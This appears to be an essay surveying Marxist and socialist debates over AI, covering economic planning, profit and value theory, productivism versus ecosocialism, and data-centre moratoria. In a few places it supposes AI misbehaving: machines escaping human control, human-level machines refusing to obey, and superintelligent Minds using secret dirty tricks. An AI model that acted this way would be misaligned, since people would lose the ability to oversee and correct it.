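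In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and the economist Michal Rozworski point out that big companies already plan. Walmart uses shared data to coordinate its stores, its warehouses and many of its suppliers, and its departments do not bid against one another for lorries. Sears, a rival retailer, split itself into units that competed with one another, and it declined badly. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that planning cannot work on a large scale. It doesn't show that planning could replace markets altogether, because Walmart buys and sells at market prices and can tell from its profits whether a plan has failed.

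Some defenders of capitalism also expect data to take over from prices. In his earlier essay *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, discusses a pro-capitalist book that predicts markets in which rich data replaces price as the main way of organising the economy. Computers may therefore weaken the case for relying on prices without helping socialism in particular.

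### Who chooses the goals

A faster computer can find a better plan only after someone has decided what counts as better. Benanav gives the example of a school system with 100 million points to invest in a year. Points are the units organisations would use for production in his proposed economy. A new AI application for teaching, with the hardware and staff to run it, would take 20 to 30 million points. A computer might forecast how much the pupils would learn and what the schools would have to go without, but it couldn't determine whether the learning was worth the sacrifice, because people who accept the same forecast can still disagree about what schools are for.

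Replacing managers with AI wouldn't remove this choice, because someone would still have to tell the AI what to aim for. Leif Weatherby argues, in an essay that The Ideas Letter summarises, that AI could replace chief executives because their job is to combine data and make decisions. Morozov calls this science fiction and says he will believe it when an AI persuades Saudi Arabia's rulers to write a billion-dollar cheque.

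Benanav wants to make that choice openly. *Beyond Capitalism I* (Benanav 2025) and its sequel propose an economy with two digital currencies. People would spend credits on consumption, while firms would use points that nobody could turn into personal wealth. Elected boards, including workers, consumers and technical experts, would decide which large investments to fund. A public database called the Data Matrix would help them forecast the consequences but would make no decisions. Firms could still use their own budgets to experiment, and markets would remain.

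In *Socialism After AI*, an essay for The Ideas Letter, Morozov objects that this treats technology as a tool that will serve whatever values people choose in advance. He argues that AI changes the people who use it, so they may find out what they want from it only by living with it. He imagines a board that orders AI to be fair, private, green and good for well-being, and produces a system that still feels as if strangers designed it "over our heads". He would rather see cities, cooperatives and movements build many different systems and keep the ones people find worth having.

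Benanav replied in *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that people's values also change in his model as they see the results of their earlier choices. He added that Morozov's local projects would need scarce engineers, chips and electricity, which a society might prefer to use for decarbonisation, and that Morozov offers no method for deciding between competing uses. Benanav is right that someone has to decide, but Morozov's objection remains important because a board's members may learn too late which questions they should have asked.

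Morozov replied in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* that Benanav was repeating an argument from the 1930s. Neoliberal economists had moved past it by 1991, when James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg argued that markets are valuable because people use them to invent new goods and purposes. On their view, even an all-knowing and benevolent planner "cannot create that which is not there". A superintelligence might partly overcome this limit by inventing new goods itself. But people would still have to find out whether they wanted them, and if the AI shaped their wishes in the process, it would be choosing their goals for them.

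Morozov also complained that Benanav says almost nothing about how to win support for such a system. *Beyond capitalism* (Benanav, 2026), a report for the think tank Autonomy, addresses the transition by proposing a sequence of reforms, each of which would shift the balance of power enough to allow the next. Morozov and Benanav both assume, as Williams and Srnicek did, that a society can still correct the mistakes it makes with AI, which would be impossible after a permanent loss of control.

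### The Culture

The left's best-known picture of life under benevolent superintelligences comes from the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks (1954–2013), a Scottish socialist. The superintelligences, called Minds, run the spaceships and artificial worlds where people live, and nobody needs money or a job. Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg have recommended or praised the books, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called them the best picture of a future after AGI.

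Boucher and McAvan think Banks gives these men a convenient story. They argue that the novels normalise "a post-political order in which superintelligent systems govern society", and that Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, makes dirty tricks look acceptable when clever machines have good intentions. They recognise that Banks is ambivalent and that other critics find as much doubt as utopia in the books. The Culture's citizens also have some politics. They vote on going to war, and a faction that opposes the war breaks away. Still, people who can't understand the Minds can hardly check them, and their freedom lasts because the Minds happen to be kind. Banks takes that kindness for granted, but someone building a superintelligence would have to create it.

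### Slow growth or fast automation?

Benanav challenged the automation optimists in two *New Left Review* essays in 2019 and in his book *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020). He agreed that economies offer too few good jobs, though he saw this more in insecure and badly paid work than in open unemployment. But he blamed slow economic growth rather than automation. Growth had slowed, he argued, because too many countries had built too much manufacturing capacity for the same world markets, and no other industry had replaced manufacturing as a source of rapid growth.

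His test relies on employment growing at roughly the rate of output growth minus productivity growth, meaning growth in output per worker or per hour. If output grows by 5% a year and productivity by 4%, employment grows by about 1%. If output growth then drops to 1% and productivity growth to 2%, employment shrinks by about 1%, even though technology is improving more slowly than before.

Manufacturing provided 22% of American jobs in 1970 and 8% in 2017. Benanav thinks this decline was caused by slowing output growth rather than accelerating automation. If automation had been the cause, productivity should have grown faster. Instead, manufacturing productivity in most rich countries grew more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s, and output growth slowed even more. Productivity growth also slowed across the American business sector, where output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947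 to 1973 and about half as fast from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

World employment has not collapsed either. Boucher and McAvan cite Christian Fuchs's figures, which show employment rising from 2.3 billion people in 1991 to 3.4 billion in 2022. They credit automation with the increase, but the world's population grew by about the same proportion, so the figures show only that automation didn't shrink employment overall.

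A weakness of Benanav's arithmetic is that it doesn't explain why output slowed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that the economist Alex Imas takes seriously a scenario in which automation destroys most jobs and the remaining income goes to capital owners who already have all they want. Automation would then reduce sales, and Benanav's two explanations would no longer be alternatives. His figures don't suggest that this happened before 2020, but they don't rule it out for the future.

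Cheaper goods can also create jobs for a time. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, cites James Bessen's finding that mechanisation at first made cloth so cheap that people bought much more of it and the mills hired more workers. Employment fell later, once people had enough clothes but the machines kept improving. A new technology can therefore look harmless to workers for a long time.

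### The evidence in 2026

Early evidence on generative AI's effect on jobs was mixed. Liu reports that software job advertisements on the website Indeed fell by 45% between the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the end of 2023. Interest rates also rose steeply in that period, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, so AI is unlikely to explain all of the fall. Meanwhile, the American labour force grew by 4 million between the end of 2022 and September 2024.

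By late 2026 hiring had stalled. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put unemployment at 4.0%, which is low by historical standards, and a loss of 6,000 jobs is tiny in an economy with more than 150 million. Payrolls could be flat because AI is discouraging firms from hiring, as the optimists' theory would predict, because demand for goods is weak, as Benanav's would, or because fewer people are joining the labour force. Comparing output with hours worked would help distinguish these explanations. If output kept growing quickly while hours did not, Benanav's explanation would be hard to defend.

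Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. Goldman's count could be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting that sales are poor, or too low, because it misses companies that quietly stop hiring. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, but laid-off designers are unlikely to get that work, and many of the jobs will end when construction is finished.

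These numbers are far from the figure used to advertise Bastani's debate with Istvan. HowTheLightGetsIn's festival listing, *The Fight for the AI Economy*, said Goldman had found that two-thirds of jobs were under threat. Goldman estimated in 2023 that about two-thirds of jobs were exposed to some degree of automation, which can mean that AI does a few of a worker's tasks. James Manyika of Google makes the same distinction in interviews recalled in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, saying that a task is much easier to automate than a job. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards told Platformer that she doesn't expect a permanently idle class, though she wants the government to repair the safety net anyway.

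Benanav's account of the decades before 2020 holds up well, and the employment figures for 2026 do not yet show the mass displacement that Bastani expected. Benanav's more recent doubts about the technology look weaker. In his reply to Morozov he wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks by themselves, "remain undelivered", but such agents now exist. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success inside one AI company may still take years to affect national productivity.

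Benanav argues in his book that abundance depends on how people organise society, not on reaching some level of technology. They could share out the necessary work and guarantee everyone a living now, without waiting for more advanced technology. His socialism therefore depends less on forecasts than Bastani's does. But his history of automation is not a guide to AGI, because the machines he studied left plenty of tasks that only people could do. Displaced workers could move to those tasks, even if the pay was worse, whereas Replacement AI would leave them very few.

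## Whether full automation would end capitalism

Some Marxists think capitalism could not survive Replacement AI, because firms that automated everything would destroy the source of their own profits. These Marxists therefore have a reason to welcome automation even when capitalists control it. Other Marxists think machines could take over the worker's role and let capitalism continue without people.

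### The falling rate of profit

In *Capital*, Marx divides a capitalist's investment into two parts. Constant capital (*c*) pays for machines, buildings and materials, while variable capital (*v*) pays for labour power. Ian Wright illustrates the difference with a restaurant in *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), an article for the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut. The cost of the vegetables reappears in the price of the meal, along with a small part of the cost of the oven, which wears out over many meals. In Marx's theory, neither adds more value than it cost, but the cooks add more value than they are paid in wages, and the difference is surplus value (*s*).

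The rate of profit is surplus value divided by the whole investment, or *s*/(*c* + *v*). Suppose the rate of surplus value, *s*/*v*, stays at 100%, so that workers add one unit of surplus value for every unit of wages. An investment of 100 then gives these results:

| Constant capital (*c*) | Variable capital (*v*) | Surplus value (*s*) | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20% |
| 98 | 2 | 2 | 2% |
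| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each firm has a good reason to replace its workers with machines, even though this hurts firms in general. The first to automate has lower costs and can still sell at the old price, so its profit rises. Once its rivals buy the same machines, the price falls and the advantage disappears, but the industry now employs less of the labour that produces surplus value. Liu points out that the economist David Ricardo blamed falling profits only on rising wages, whereas Marx blamed automation itself.

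Marx expected the rate of surplus value to rise as machines made workers' food and clothes cheaper. That can slow the fall in the profit rate but not prevent it. In the second row of the table, workers add 4 units of value, of which 2 go to wages and 2 to profit. Even if they worked for nothing, the profit would be 4 on an investment of 98, or about 4%.

Cheaper machines are a bigger problem for the argument. If robots build the robots, *c* falls too, because in Marx's theory a machine's value also comes from labour. With no labour at any stage, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which has no definite value. Total surplus value would still be zero, but the fall shown in the table depends on machines that took a lot of human labour to make.

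The argument also depends on the premise that only labour adds surplus value. *A Reconsideration of Surplus Value, Machines, and Profit* (2022), a letter to the same magazine, reports the economist Steve Keen's objection that Marx simply assumed machines add none.

### Mandel's absolute limit

In *Late Capitalism* (1972), the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel called full automation "the absolute inner limit of the capitalist mode of production", as quoted in Tessa Morris-Suzuki's *Robots and Capitalism* (1984). He inferred that automation could never spread to the whole economy while capitalism lasted. In *Marx, the Present Crisis and the Future of Labour* (1985), he predicted a long depression instead, with partial automation, high unemployment and growing pressure on wages. He thought robots could cut the working week to ten hours under socialism.

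In the last chapter of *Late Capitalism*, Mandel says it is equally wrong for socialists to put off overthrowing capitalism until automation is general and to hope that automation will abolish capitalism by itself.

He also claimed that capital would increasingly resist automation, but individual firms seem to have little reason to do so. A firm that refuses a cheaper machine loses money at once, while any damage to the average rate of profit is shared by all firms. Peter Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, therefore expects competition to spread automation through the whole economy. This seems more likely, so capitalism's inner limit is not a reliable way to stop firms from building AGI.

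Ross also quotes a passage from the third volume of *Capital* that Mandel had used. In it, Marx writes that a development which reduced the absolute number of workers "would cause a revolution", because most people would no longer have a place in production. This mechanism is different from a falling rate of profit, and it could operate even if the labour theory of value were false, provided that people without jobs still had the power to make a revolution.

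Morris-Suzuki accepts that total automation is incompatible with capitalism but thinks firms can get a long way towards it. Software never wears out, so the labour of writing it is spread over an unlimited number of products. Once competitors have similar software, the profit on each product falls, and firms must keep designing new products and methods. Surplus value then comes mostly from the people who design them. Morris-Suzuki's example is Japan, where the number of robots rose from about 3,000 in 1978 to over 19,000 in 1982, while manufacturing employment grew slightly from the mid-1970s and the profit rate stayed between 5% and 6%. This "perpetual innovation economy" describes the software industry fairly well, but it depends on human innovators, whose work AGI could also do.

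### Can a machine create value?

Wright tests Marx's premise by imagining a taxi driver hidden in a box. A robot that costs exactly as much and does exactly the same work secretly replaces the driver. The company's profit doesn't change, so the robot now seems to produce the surplus value that the driver produced before. Wright rejects several standard Marxist replies, including that value is a social relation between people, because they restate the theory without addressing the example.

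Wright himself replies that Marx was explaining changes in profit rather than its level. Suppose Uber switches to robots while Lyft keeps its human drivers, and customers start wanting restaurant meals delivered. Lyft's drivers notice and begin carrying food between passengers, while Uber's robots go on driving taxis. Wright concludes that humans have "universal causal powers": in any job they can find ways to work harder or smarter, whereas a machine can only do what someone built it for.

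The example is already out of date, since an AI agent can now read about a new market and suggest a way to enter it. Wright partly anticipated this. He expected future machines to be "hybrid capital", able to produce surplus value for a time before becoming obsolete, and thought the distinction between human and machine labour would probably disappear eventually. He added that machines equal to people would probably not obey them.

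Ross replies that Wright has misread Marx. Albert Einstein developed special relativity in his spare time while working at a patent office. The theory later transformed production, but in Marx's terms only the office work could count towards profit, because only that was wage labour. By the same reasoning, slaves produced no surplus value, however inventive they were. For Ross, the difference between a worker and a machine lies in the market. If a robot made goods worth more than the robot cost, investors would build more such robots until the price of the goods fell and the gain disappeared.

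He extends this to a robot that can reproduce itself. It works ten hours a day, spends four on its own upkeep and reproduction, and makes a widget in the other six. Since the robot costs nothing to replace, competition drives the price of widgets to zero. Its owner has plenty of widgets but cannot make a profit by selling them.

This argument works only if anyone can have as many robots as they like. Real robots need chips, land and electricity, and whoever owned these could charge for them. Ross answers a similar objection about monopolies by saying that a monopolist merely takes profit from other capitalists. That may be correct within Marx's theory, but the monopolist would still be rich.

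AGI complicates both explanations of why people create value and machines do not. If people create value because they can adapt to any task, an AGI that could do the same would presumably create value too. If machines create no value because firms buy and sell them, an AGI that nobody owned and that had to sell its labour to survive might be an exception.

### Capitalism without human workers

In *Human Material in the Communication of Capital*, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen (2013) argues that people take part in capitalist exchange by filling roles such as buyer and seller, and that other things can fill them. Trading software, for example, already buys and sells shares with little human involvement. In "Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?", a 2013 conference paper, he asks whether machines could also fill the worker's role in production. Orthodox Marxists answer no, because androids "are values already",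 meaning products that somebody has made and sold. Kjøsen thinks AI challenges a theory of value that Marx restricted to humans. He followed the paper with a German article in 2018.

Marx distinguished human labour from the work of animals and machines by creativity, imagination and the ability to learn. *Inhuman Power* (Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, 2019) argues that an AGI might have all of these and so change from fixed capital into a proletarian, as Bozkurt (2023) explains in a review of the book. To be a proletarian, it would also have to sell its labour power to live. The blog summary *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* describes how this could happen if an AGI were a legal person that had to earn wages to buy electricity and computing power.

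It is unclear why a company would pay wages to a machine it could own. A machine proletariat would probably appear only if governments gave AGIs legal rights or the AGIs won such rights for themselves. If firms kept AGIs as property, Ross would say the machines still produced no surplus value.

In *Inhuman Power*, Dyer-Witheford and colleagues conclude that AI, on its present course, is an "ultimate weapon for capital" that will make humanity obsolete unless a communist revolution prevents it. Marx and Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* that the bourgeoisie produces its own gravediggers, the workers. On Dyer-Witheford and colleagues' view, AI could let capital do without these workers. Khreiche (2020) quotes the book's remark that humanity might come to resemble "outdated hardware". The book is more certain about the danger than about its timing, and it criticises writers who exaggerate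 what AI can do today.

Steinhoff and Kjøsen later used this against left accelerationism. In their introduction to an issue of New Proposals (2021), they complain that left accelerationists have dropped the conflict between capital and labour and passed over the question of how capitalism would end. They warn that speeding up technology might lead to the future the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects, in which companies need "business models" even after machines surpass people in every respect.

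### Who would buy the products?

The economist Branko Milanović discusses the rate of profit in *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* (Jacobin, July 2026). He writes that, as far as he knows, nobody had asked from a Marxist point of view what AI would do to the economy. Mandel and Morris-Suzuki had, however, asked much the same question about robots. Milanović agrees that profit would fall to zero if the whole economy were automated, but he thinks a second sector could preserve profit. In that sector, people would do work that customers value more when a human does it, such as nursing, sport, cooking and the best teaching.

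Suppose the automated sector invests 98 in constant capital and 2 in wages, and the human sector invests 20 and 80. With the rate of surplus value at 100% again, workers produce 2 units of surplus value in the first sector and 80 in the second. Marx held that competition evens out profit rates, because investors leave industries with low returns. Both sectors therefore earn a profit rate of 41%, which is the total surplus value of 82 divided by the total investment of 200. The automated firms receive 41 units of profit, although their own workers produced only 2.

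Large profits at an AI company are therefore not evidence against Marx's theory, and heavy spending with uncertain returns does little to confirm it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* treats the current boom as the kind of overinvestment Marx associated with falling profits, but investors also overbuilt railways in the nineteenth century, and capitalism survived. The theory could be clearly tested only if the human sector had almost disappeared.

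Whether that sector would last is uncertain. People may always prefer a human ice-skater, as Milanović says. One reader replied on the blog that children who grow up with AI-made music and writing may care less about who made them.

Milanović also gives a reason for collapse that does not depend on Marx's theory. If nobody earns wages, it is unclear who would buy the products. Stiefenhofer (2025) makes a similar argument from outside Marxism in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*. Mandel told a joke about the problem, in which a factory manager asks a trade unionist what will become of the union when robots replace the workers, and the unionist asks what will become of the profits, since robots don't buy goods.

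Another reader answered Milanović with a result from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. In a simple economy without a government or foreign trade, all income is either wages or profits, and all spending is either consumption or investment. If workers spend everything they earn, wages and workers' consumption cancel out, so profits equal what capitalists consume plus what they invest. If capitalists spend 30 on luxuries and 70 on data centres, total profits are 100 whether wages are 500 or zero. Profits can therefore exist without wages, because the robots' owners still buy goods, but Kalecki's equation doesn't show that they would keep spending enough to avoid a slump.

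### What depends on the dispute

If profit did collapse, socialism would not necessarily follow. Ross thinks class struggle would decide between socialism and "techno-slavery", and his example suggests how techno-slavery could come about. Owners who cannot sell widgets at a profit still have the widgets and the robots, so they could stop producing for the market and have the machines supply them directly. That would end capitalism in Marx's sense, but everyone else might be worse off than before.

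If profit did not collapse, socialists who had waited for a collapse would have wasted the years in which workers could still stop production by striking. Mandel's advice not to wait therefore makes sense whether or not profit would collapse. The dispute matters more for how confident socialists can be that AGI would help them, and neither side gives them much reason for confidence.

People who reject the labour theory of value, as most economists do, can set the dispute aside and ask who would own what the machines produce. Stiefenhofer expects AGI to shift economic power to the owners of capital, without relying on a theory of surplus value. Wages might even stay at their current level while their share of a much larger total income shrank almost to nothing. Most people's living standards would then depend on who owned the machines and how much the owners were required to share, whether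 economists called the owners' income surplus value, rent or a return on capital.

Mandel ended his 1985 paper by asking whether anyone could control the machines, a question that the rate of profit does not answer and that he said Marxists had not yet considered. He accepted that intelligent machines might in principle escape human control but thought this was far off, partly because no computer could work out every possible game of chess. Computers have since beaten the best human players without doing so. He also thought humanity could stop making such machines if it had to, but only if it gained full control over its tools, which for him meant abolishing private property and competition. This gives Marxists a reason to expect that competing firms would fail to stop in time, but it fits badly with Mandel's other claim that capital would hold automation back.

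## Productivist and ecosocialist Marxism on advanced AI

Marxists who agree about how automation affects profit still disagree about whether a socialist society should want ever more powerful machines. Productivists think it should, because communism needs abundance. Ecosocialists reply that some of what has been built under capitalism damages the natural conditions people depend on, and many of them include AI in this.

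### Why productivists want abundance

Marx and Engels argued in *The German Ideology* (written 1845–46) that communism requires a great growth of the productive forces. A revolution in a poor society would only spread poverty, so people would go back to fighting over necessities and the old order would return. Leon Trotsky used the same idea in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936) to explain the Soviet bureaucracy. He compared it to a policeman who keeps order in a long queue when shops have too few goods, and who makes sure he gets his own share.

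This argument gives socialists a reason to want AGI. If shortages bring class rule back, machines that can do skilled work could help prevent that by reducing shortages. The argument doesn't require AI to destroy profit, so it could be right even if the labour theory of value is wrong.

Leigh Phillips's *Austerity Ecology and the Collapse-Porn Addicts* (2015) is the most combative recent defence of productivism. In *Two (wrong) views on Marx, degrowth, and productivism*, republished by LINKS, the editors of the socialist journal Monthly Review criticise the book and quote Phillips's claims that "Energy is freedom. Growth is freedom" and that infinite growth is possible on a finite planet. His March 2025 essay *Where Has the Left's Technological Audacity Gone?* begins with the effective accelerationists, who by then had made techno-optimism fashionable again. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, quoted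 in Transformer, similarly complains that the left has "completely abdicated" its part in discussing humanity's long-range future.

Phillips and the geographer Matt Huber also make the political argument that a movement that asks workers to accept less will struggle to recruit them. In Jacobin's *Kohei Saito's "Start From Scratch" Degrowth Communism* (2024), they point out that roughly 60% of Americans live from one pay cheque to the next, and object to environmentalists who tell even these people that they consume too much. Thomas Smith, in Resilience's *Technology, Ecology and the Commons* (2024), quotes the two as saying that clean energy would remove the climate's limit on energy use, leaving only "the laws of physics and logic". On this view, a nuclear-powered data centre is no more objectionable than a nuclear-powered hospital.

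*AI's potential to change society* (Case, 2026) applies the argument directly to AGI. John Case, a former union organiser writing in a personal capacity on the US Communist Party's website, predicts that AGI will eliminate factory and farm labour and, like Bastani, expects abundance to undermine profit. He expects demand for AGI to overcome every obstacle, including limited energy supply. He admits that workers would still have to end monopoly capitalism, which raises the same problem of lost leverage as Bastani's plan. He calls for United Nations control of AI.

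Phillips's argument from scarcity shows only that socialism needs enough food, housing and medicine for people to stop fighting over them, not that more is always better. Much of what people compete for after that, such as political influence or a house by the sea, is scarce for reasons that machines can't change. Rich countries may already produce enough, as Benanav believes, although many poor countries clearly don't.

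### New quality productive forces

The Chinese Communist Party has turned a version of productivism into state policy. Xi Jinping introduced the phrase "new quality productive forces" in September 2023, and the government put developing these forces first among its tasks for 2024. The phrase refers to growth from innovation and higher productivity, instead of from more labour, land and investment, in fields such as AI, robotics and clean energy. According to Case, Xi wants the next five-year plan to bring about an "intelligent society".

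In January 2024, Xi justified the policy in Marxist terms, telling the party's leadership that relations of production have to suit the productive forces, so the party must reform education, finance and the markets for technology and data. Marx wrote in his 1859 Preface that a conflict between forces and relations begins an era of revolution. Xi's version, which serves the ruling party's interests, has the party foresee the conflict and adjust the relations itself.

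Xi also described the new productive forces as green in themselves. This description is plausible for solar panels and batteries but not for a data centre in a country that still generates about half its electricity from coal. The doctrine is about growth and independence from foreign technology, while the government deals with AI safety in separate rules.

### Productive forces that become destructive

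*The German Ideology* also contains a passage that ecosocialists like, in which Marx and Engels write that under private property the productive forces develop one-sidedly and "for the majority they become destructive forces". Michael Pröbsting, a socialist writer, builds on this passage in LINKS's *AI, Marxism & productive forces*. He accuses many Marxists, from Stalin to Bastani, Srnicek and Williams, of treating technology as neutral. In his view, owners influence what gets invented as well as how people use it. Oil companies held back alternatives to petrol cars for decades, and states pay scientists to develop biological weapons and surveillance. He calls AI "just another example" and takes seriously the 2023 statement in which AI experts warned of extinction.

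Pröbsting moves too quickly from one danger to another. The influence of owners can explain why employers buy software to monitor their staff, but it doesn't explain how AI could kill everyone. He cites the experts' statement without discussing their reasons. Marx and Engels also blamed private property for the destruction, which suggests that new owners could end it.

Ecosocialists often make a stronger claim, that some technologies would be harmful whoever owned them. In a passage Pröbsting quotes, Fred Magdoff and the sociologist John Bellamy Foster argue that capitalism favours technologies that use more energy and materials, such as fossil fuels and toxic synthetic chemicals, as long as somebody else bears the cost. Marx concluded from the Paris Commune of 1871 that workers could not simply take over the existing state machinery. The sociologist Michael Löwy, who has adopted Walter Benjamin's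 image of revolution as an emergency brake, thinks the same is true of the machinery of production. Kohei Saito adds that capitalists organise work so that managers plan and workers follow instructions. That division would continue in a publicly owned factory unless somebody redesigned the work.

Huber and Phillips accept that capitalists develop only profitable innovations. Smith replies that it would be an incredible coincidence if those were also the innovations socialism needed. But productivists don't need such a coincidence, because they can keep vaccines and washing machines while scrapping surveillance software. Ecosocialists would also choose among technologies, but they would scrap more.

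A coal-fired power station emits carbon dioxide whoever owns it, whereas a new manager can switch off workplace monitoring software. An AGI with dangerous goals would be more like the power station. Ecosocialists therefore have a useful idea that the repurposing plan lacks, which is that some technologies do harm whoever owns them. However, they developed this idea for machines that serve profit too well, which a misaligned AGI might not do.

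### The metabolic rift and the late Marx

Foster gave the name "metabolic rift" to an idea he found in Marx's *Capital*. Marx had read the chemist Justus von Liebig on soil exhaustion. Crops take nutrients out of the soil. When people eat the crops nearby, many of those nutrients return to the soil as waste, but when the food goes to a distant city, they end up in a river. Marx wrote that capitalist production, by crowding people into towns, "disturbs the circulation of matter between man and the soil". Ecosocialists have extended the idea to other natural cycles. For example, burning fossil fuels releases carbon faster than forests and oceans can absorb it.

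Huber and Phillips deny that this rift exists because, as Smith quotes them, nature has no balance to upset. They point out that artificial fertiliser replaced the missing nutrients. The Monthly Review editors answer that nobody needs nature to be balanced, only for the earth to remain a safe home for people and other species. Much of this disagreement is about words, since Huber and Phillips also count climate change and nitrogen pollution as threats to humans. Fertiliser supports both sides, because it prevented famine, but factories usually make it from natural gas and it pollutes rivers when it washes off fields.

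Saito defended Foster's account of Marx in *Karl Marx's Ecosocialism* (2017) and went beyond it in *Marx in the Anthropocene* and *Slow Down*. He now claims that Marx believed in growth until the 1860s, changed his mind after 1868 while studying natural science and non-capitalist societies, and was by the end of his life a "degrowth communist" who wanted a steady-state economy. In *Was Karl Marx a Degrowth Communist?*, the geographer Brian Napoletano checks this claim against the texts Saito cites.

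| Text by Marx | Saito's reading | Napoletano's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to Engels, March 1868 | Marx finds the same "socialist tendency" in a historian of German communes and a critic of destructive farming, and so connects equality with sustainability | Marx discusses the two men separately and says only that neither noticed the tendency in his own work |
| *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, 1875 | The "springs of common wealth" that will flow more abundantly are shared goods, not greater output | The same sentence says that the productive forces must also have increased |
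| Drafts of a letter to Vera Zasulich, 1881 | Russian peasant communes offer a model of an economy without growth | Marx wants the communes to take over capitalism's achievements, including "machine-assisted agriculture" |

Napoletano also complains that Saito accuses Engels, the philosopher Georg Lukács and even Marx of misdescribing their own work when it contradicts his thesis. Foster adds that Marx could hardly have meant "degrowth" in the modern sense when industry existed in only a small corner of the world. In Saito's defence, Marx left his late research unfinished, so any account of where it was heading involves some reconstruction. The objections are still convincing, especially the one about the Zasulich drafts.

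They don't refute degrowth as a policy for today, though, and Foster supports planned degrowth in rich countries. Marx's approval wouldn't make degrowth right either. Napoletano's complaint that Saito never defines growth matters more for AI. Growth could mean a larger gross domestic product, greater use of energy and materials, or more output per hour of work. AGI could raise output per hour without using more materials if people took the gain as free time. Degrowth therefore doesn't rule out AGI in principle, but it may conflict with the way companies are building AI.

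### Electricity and water for data centres

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres' electricity use will roughly double from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. World electricity consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres' share was about 1.7%, and it should reach around 3% by 2030. Data centres' emissions would also double, to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or roughly 2% of the total from electricity generation.

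These percentages support the productivists' case, and productivists can also cite the IEA's estimate that well-known uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035. But that saving depends on removing many barriers, whereas companies are already building the data centres.

The IEA's efficiency figures are more helpful to ecosocialists. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025 because people used AI more and for harder work. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple text question. Ecosocialists have long argued that capitalists use efficiency gains to expand production, as happened here. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) notes that data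 centres ended two decades of flat electricity demand in the United States, and takes this as evidence against the idea that endless growth is compatible with climate policy.

Figures for water are older and rougher. In its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the IEA estimated that data centres consumed about 560 billion litres a year worldwide, much of it at the power stations that supply them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres alone consumed about 66 billion litres on site in 2023 and about 800 billion through their electricity. The American total is larger than the world total, probably because the two bodies count water at power stations differently, for example water that evaporates from reservoirs behind dams. The on-site figure is more reliable, and it is small by national standards, since American farms take more water for irrigation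 in a day than data centres consume on site in a year.

A large data centre can strain a dry town's water supply even when average water use nationally is low. Electricity prices also depend on local conditions, and the IEA finds that new demand can lower them where the grid has spare capacity and raise them where it doesn't. The resource argument against data centres is therefore strong only in some places, which supports local limits better than a ban everywhere.

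### The moratorium and the building unions

Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centres in a December 2025 video, according to Construction Executive's *Data Center Debate* (2026). More than 200 consumer and environmental groups also asked Congress for one, INET's *One Affordability Battle After Another* reports. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium bill in March 2026. On 17 November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, several current and incoming House members spoke at an event hosted by the campaign group Food & Water Watch and urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

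The demand now extends beyond the left. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes the Republican senator's call for a pause. In July, New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) cites a survey in which opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in March to 61% in July.

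The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* is only partly about ecology. It opens with warnings of catastrophe, among them the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". Companies could not build or upgrade AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions. Under those laws, the federal government would have to approve AI products before their release and ensure they did not threaten "the future of humanity". Other conditions cover job losses, electricity bills, the climate and the right of local communities to refuse a project. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

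Building unions object that a moratorium would take away their members' work. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) quotes a memo in which the electricians' union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, asked its members to lobby against any ban and for strong labour standards. In Fortune (2026), a spokesman for the union's Washington-area branch estimates that data centres provide at least half of the branch's working hours. Jacobin cites an estimate that about a third of data-centre construction is unionised, three times the rate for construction generally. Union opposition has helped defeat state bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

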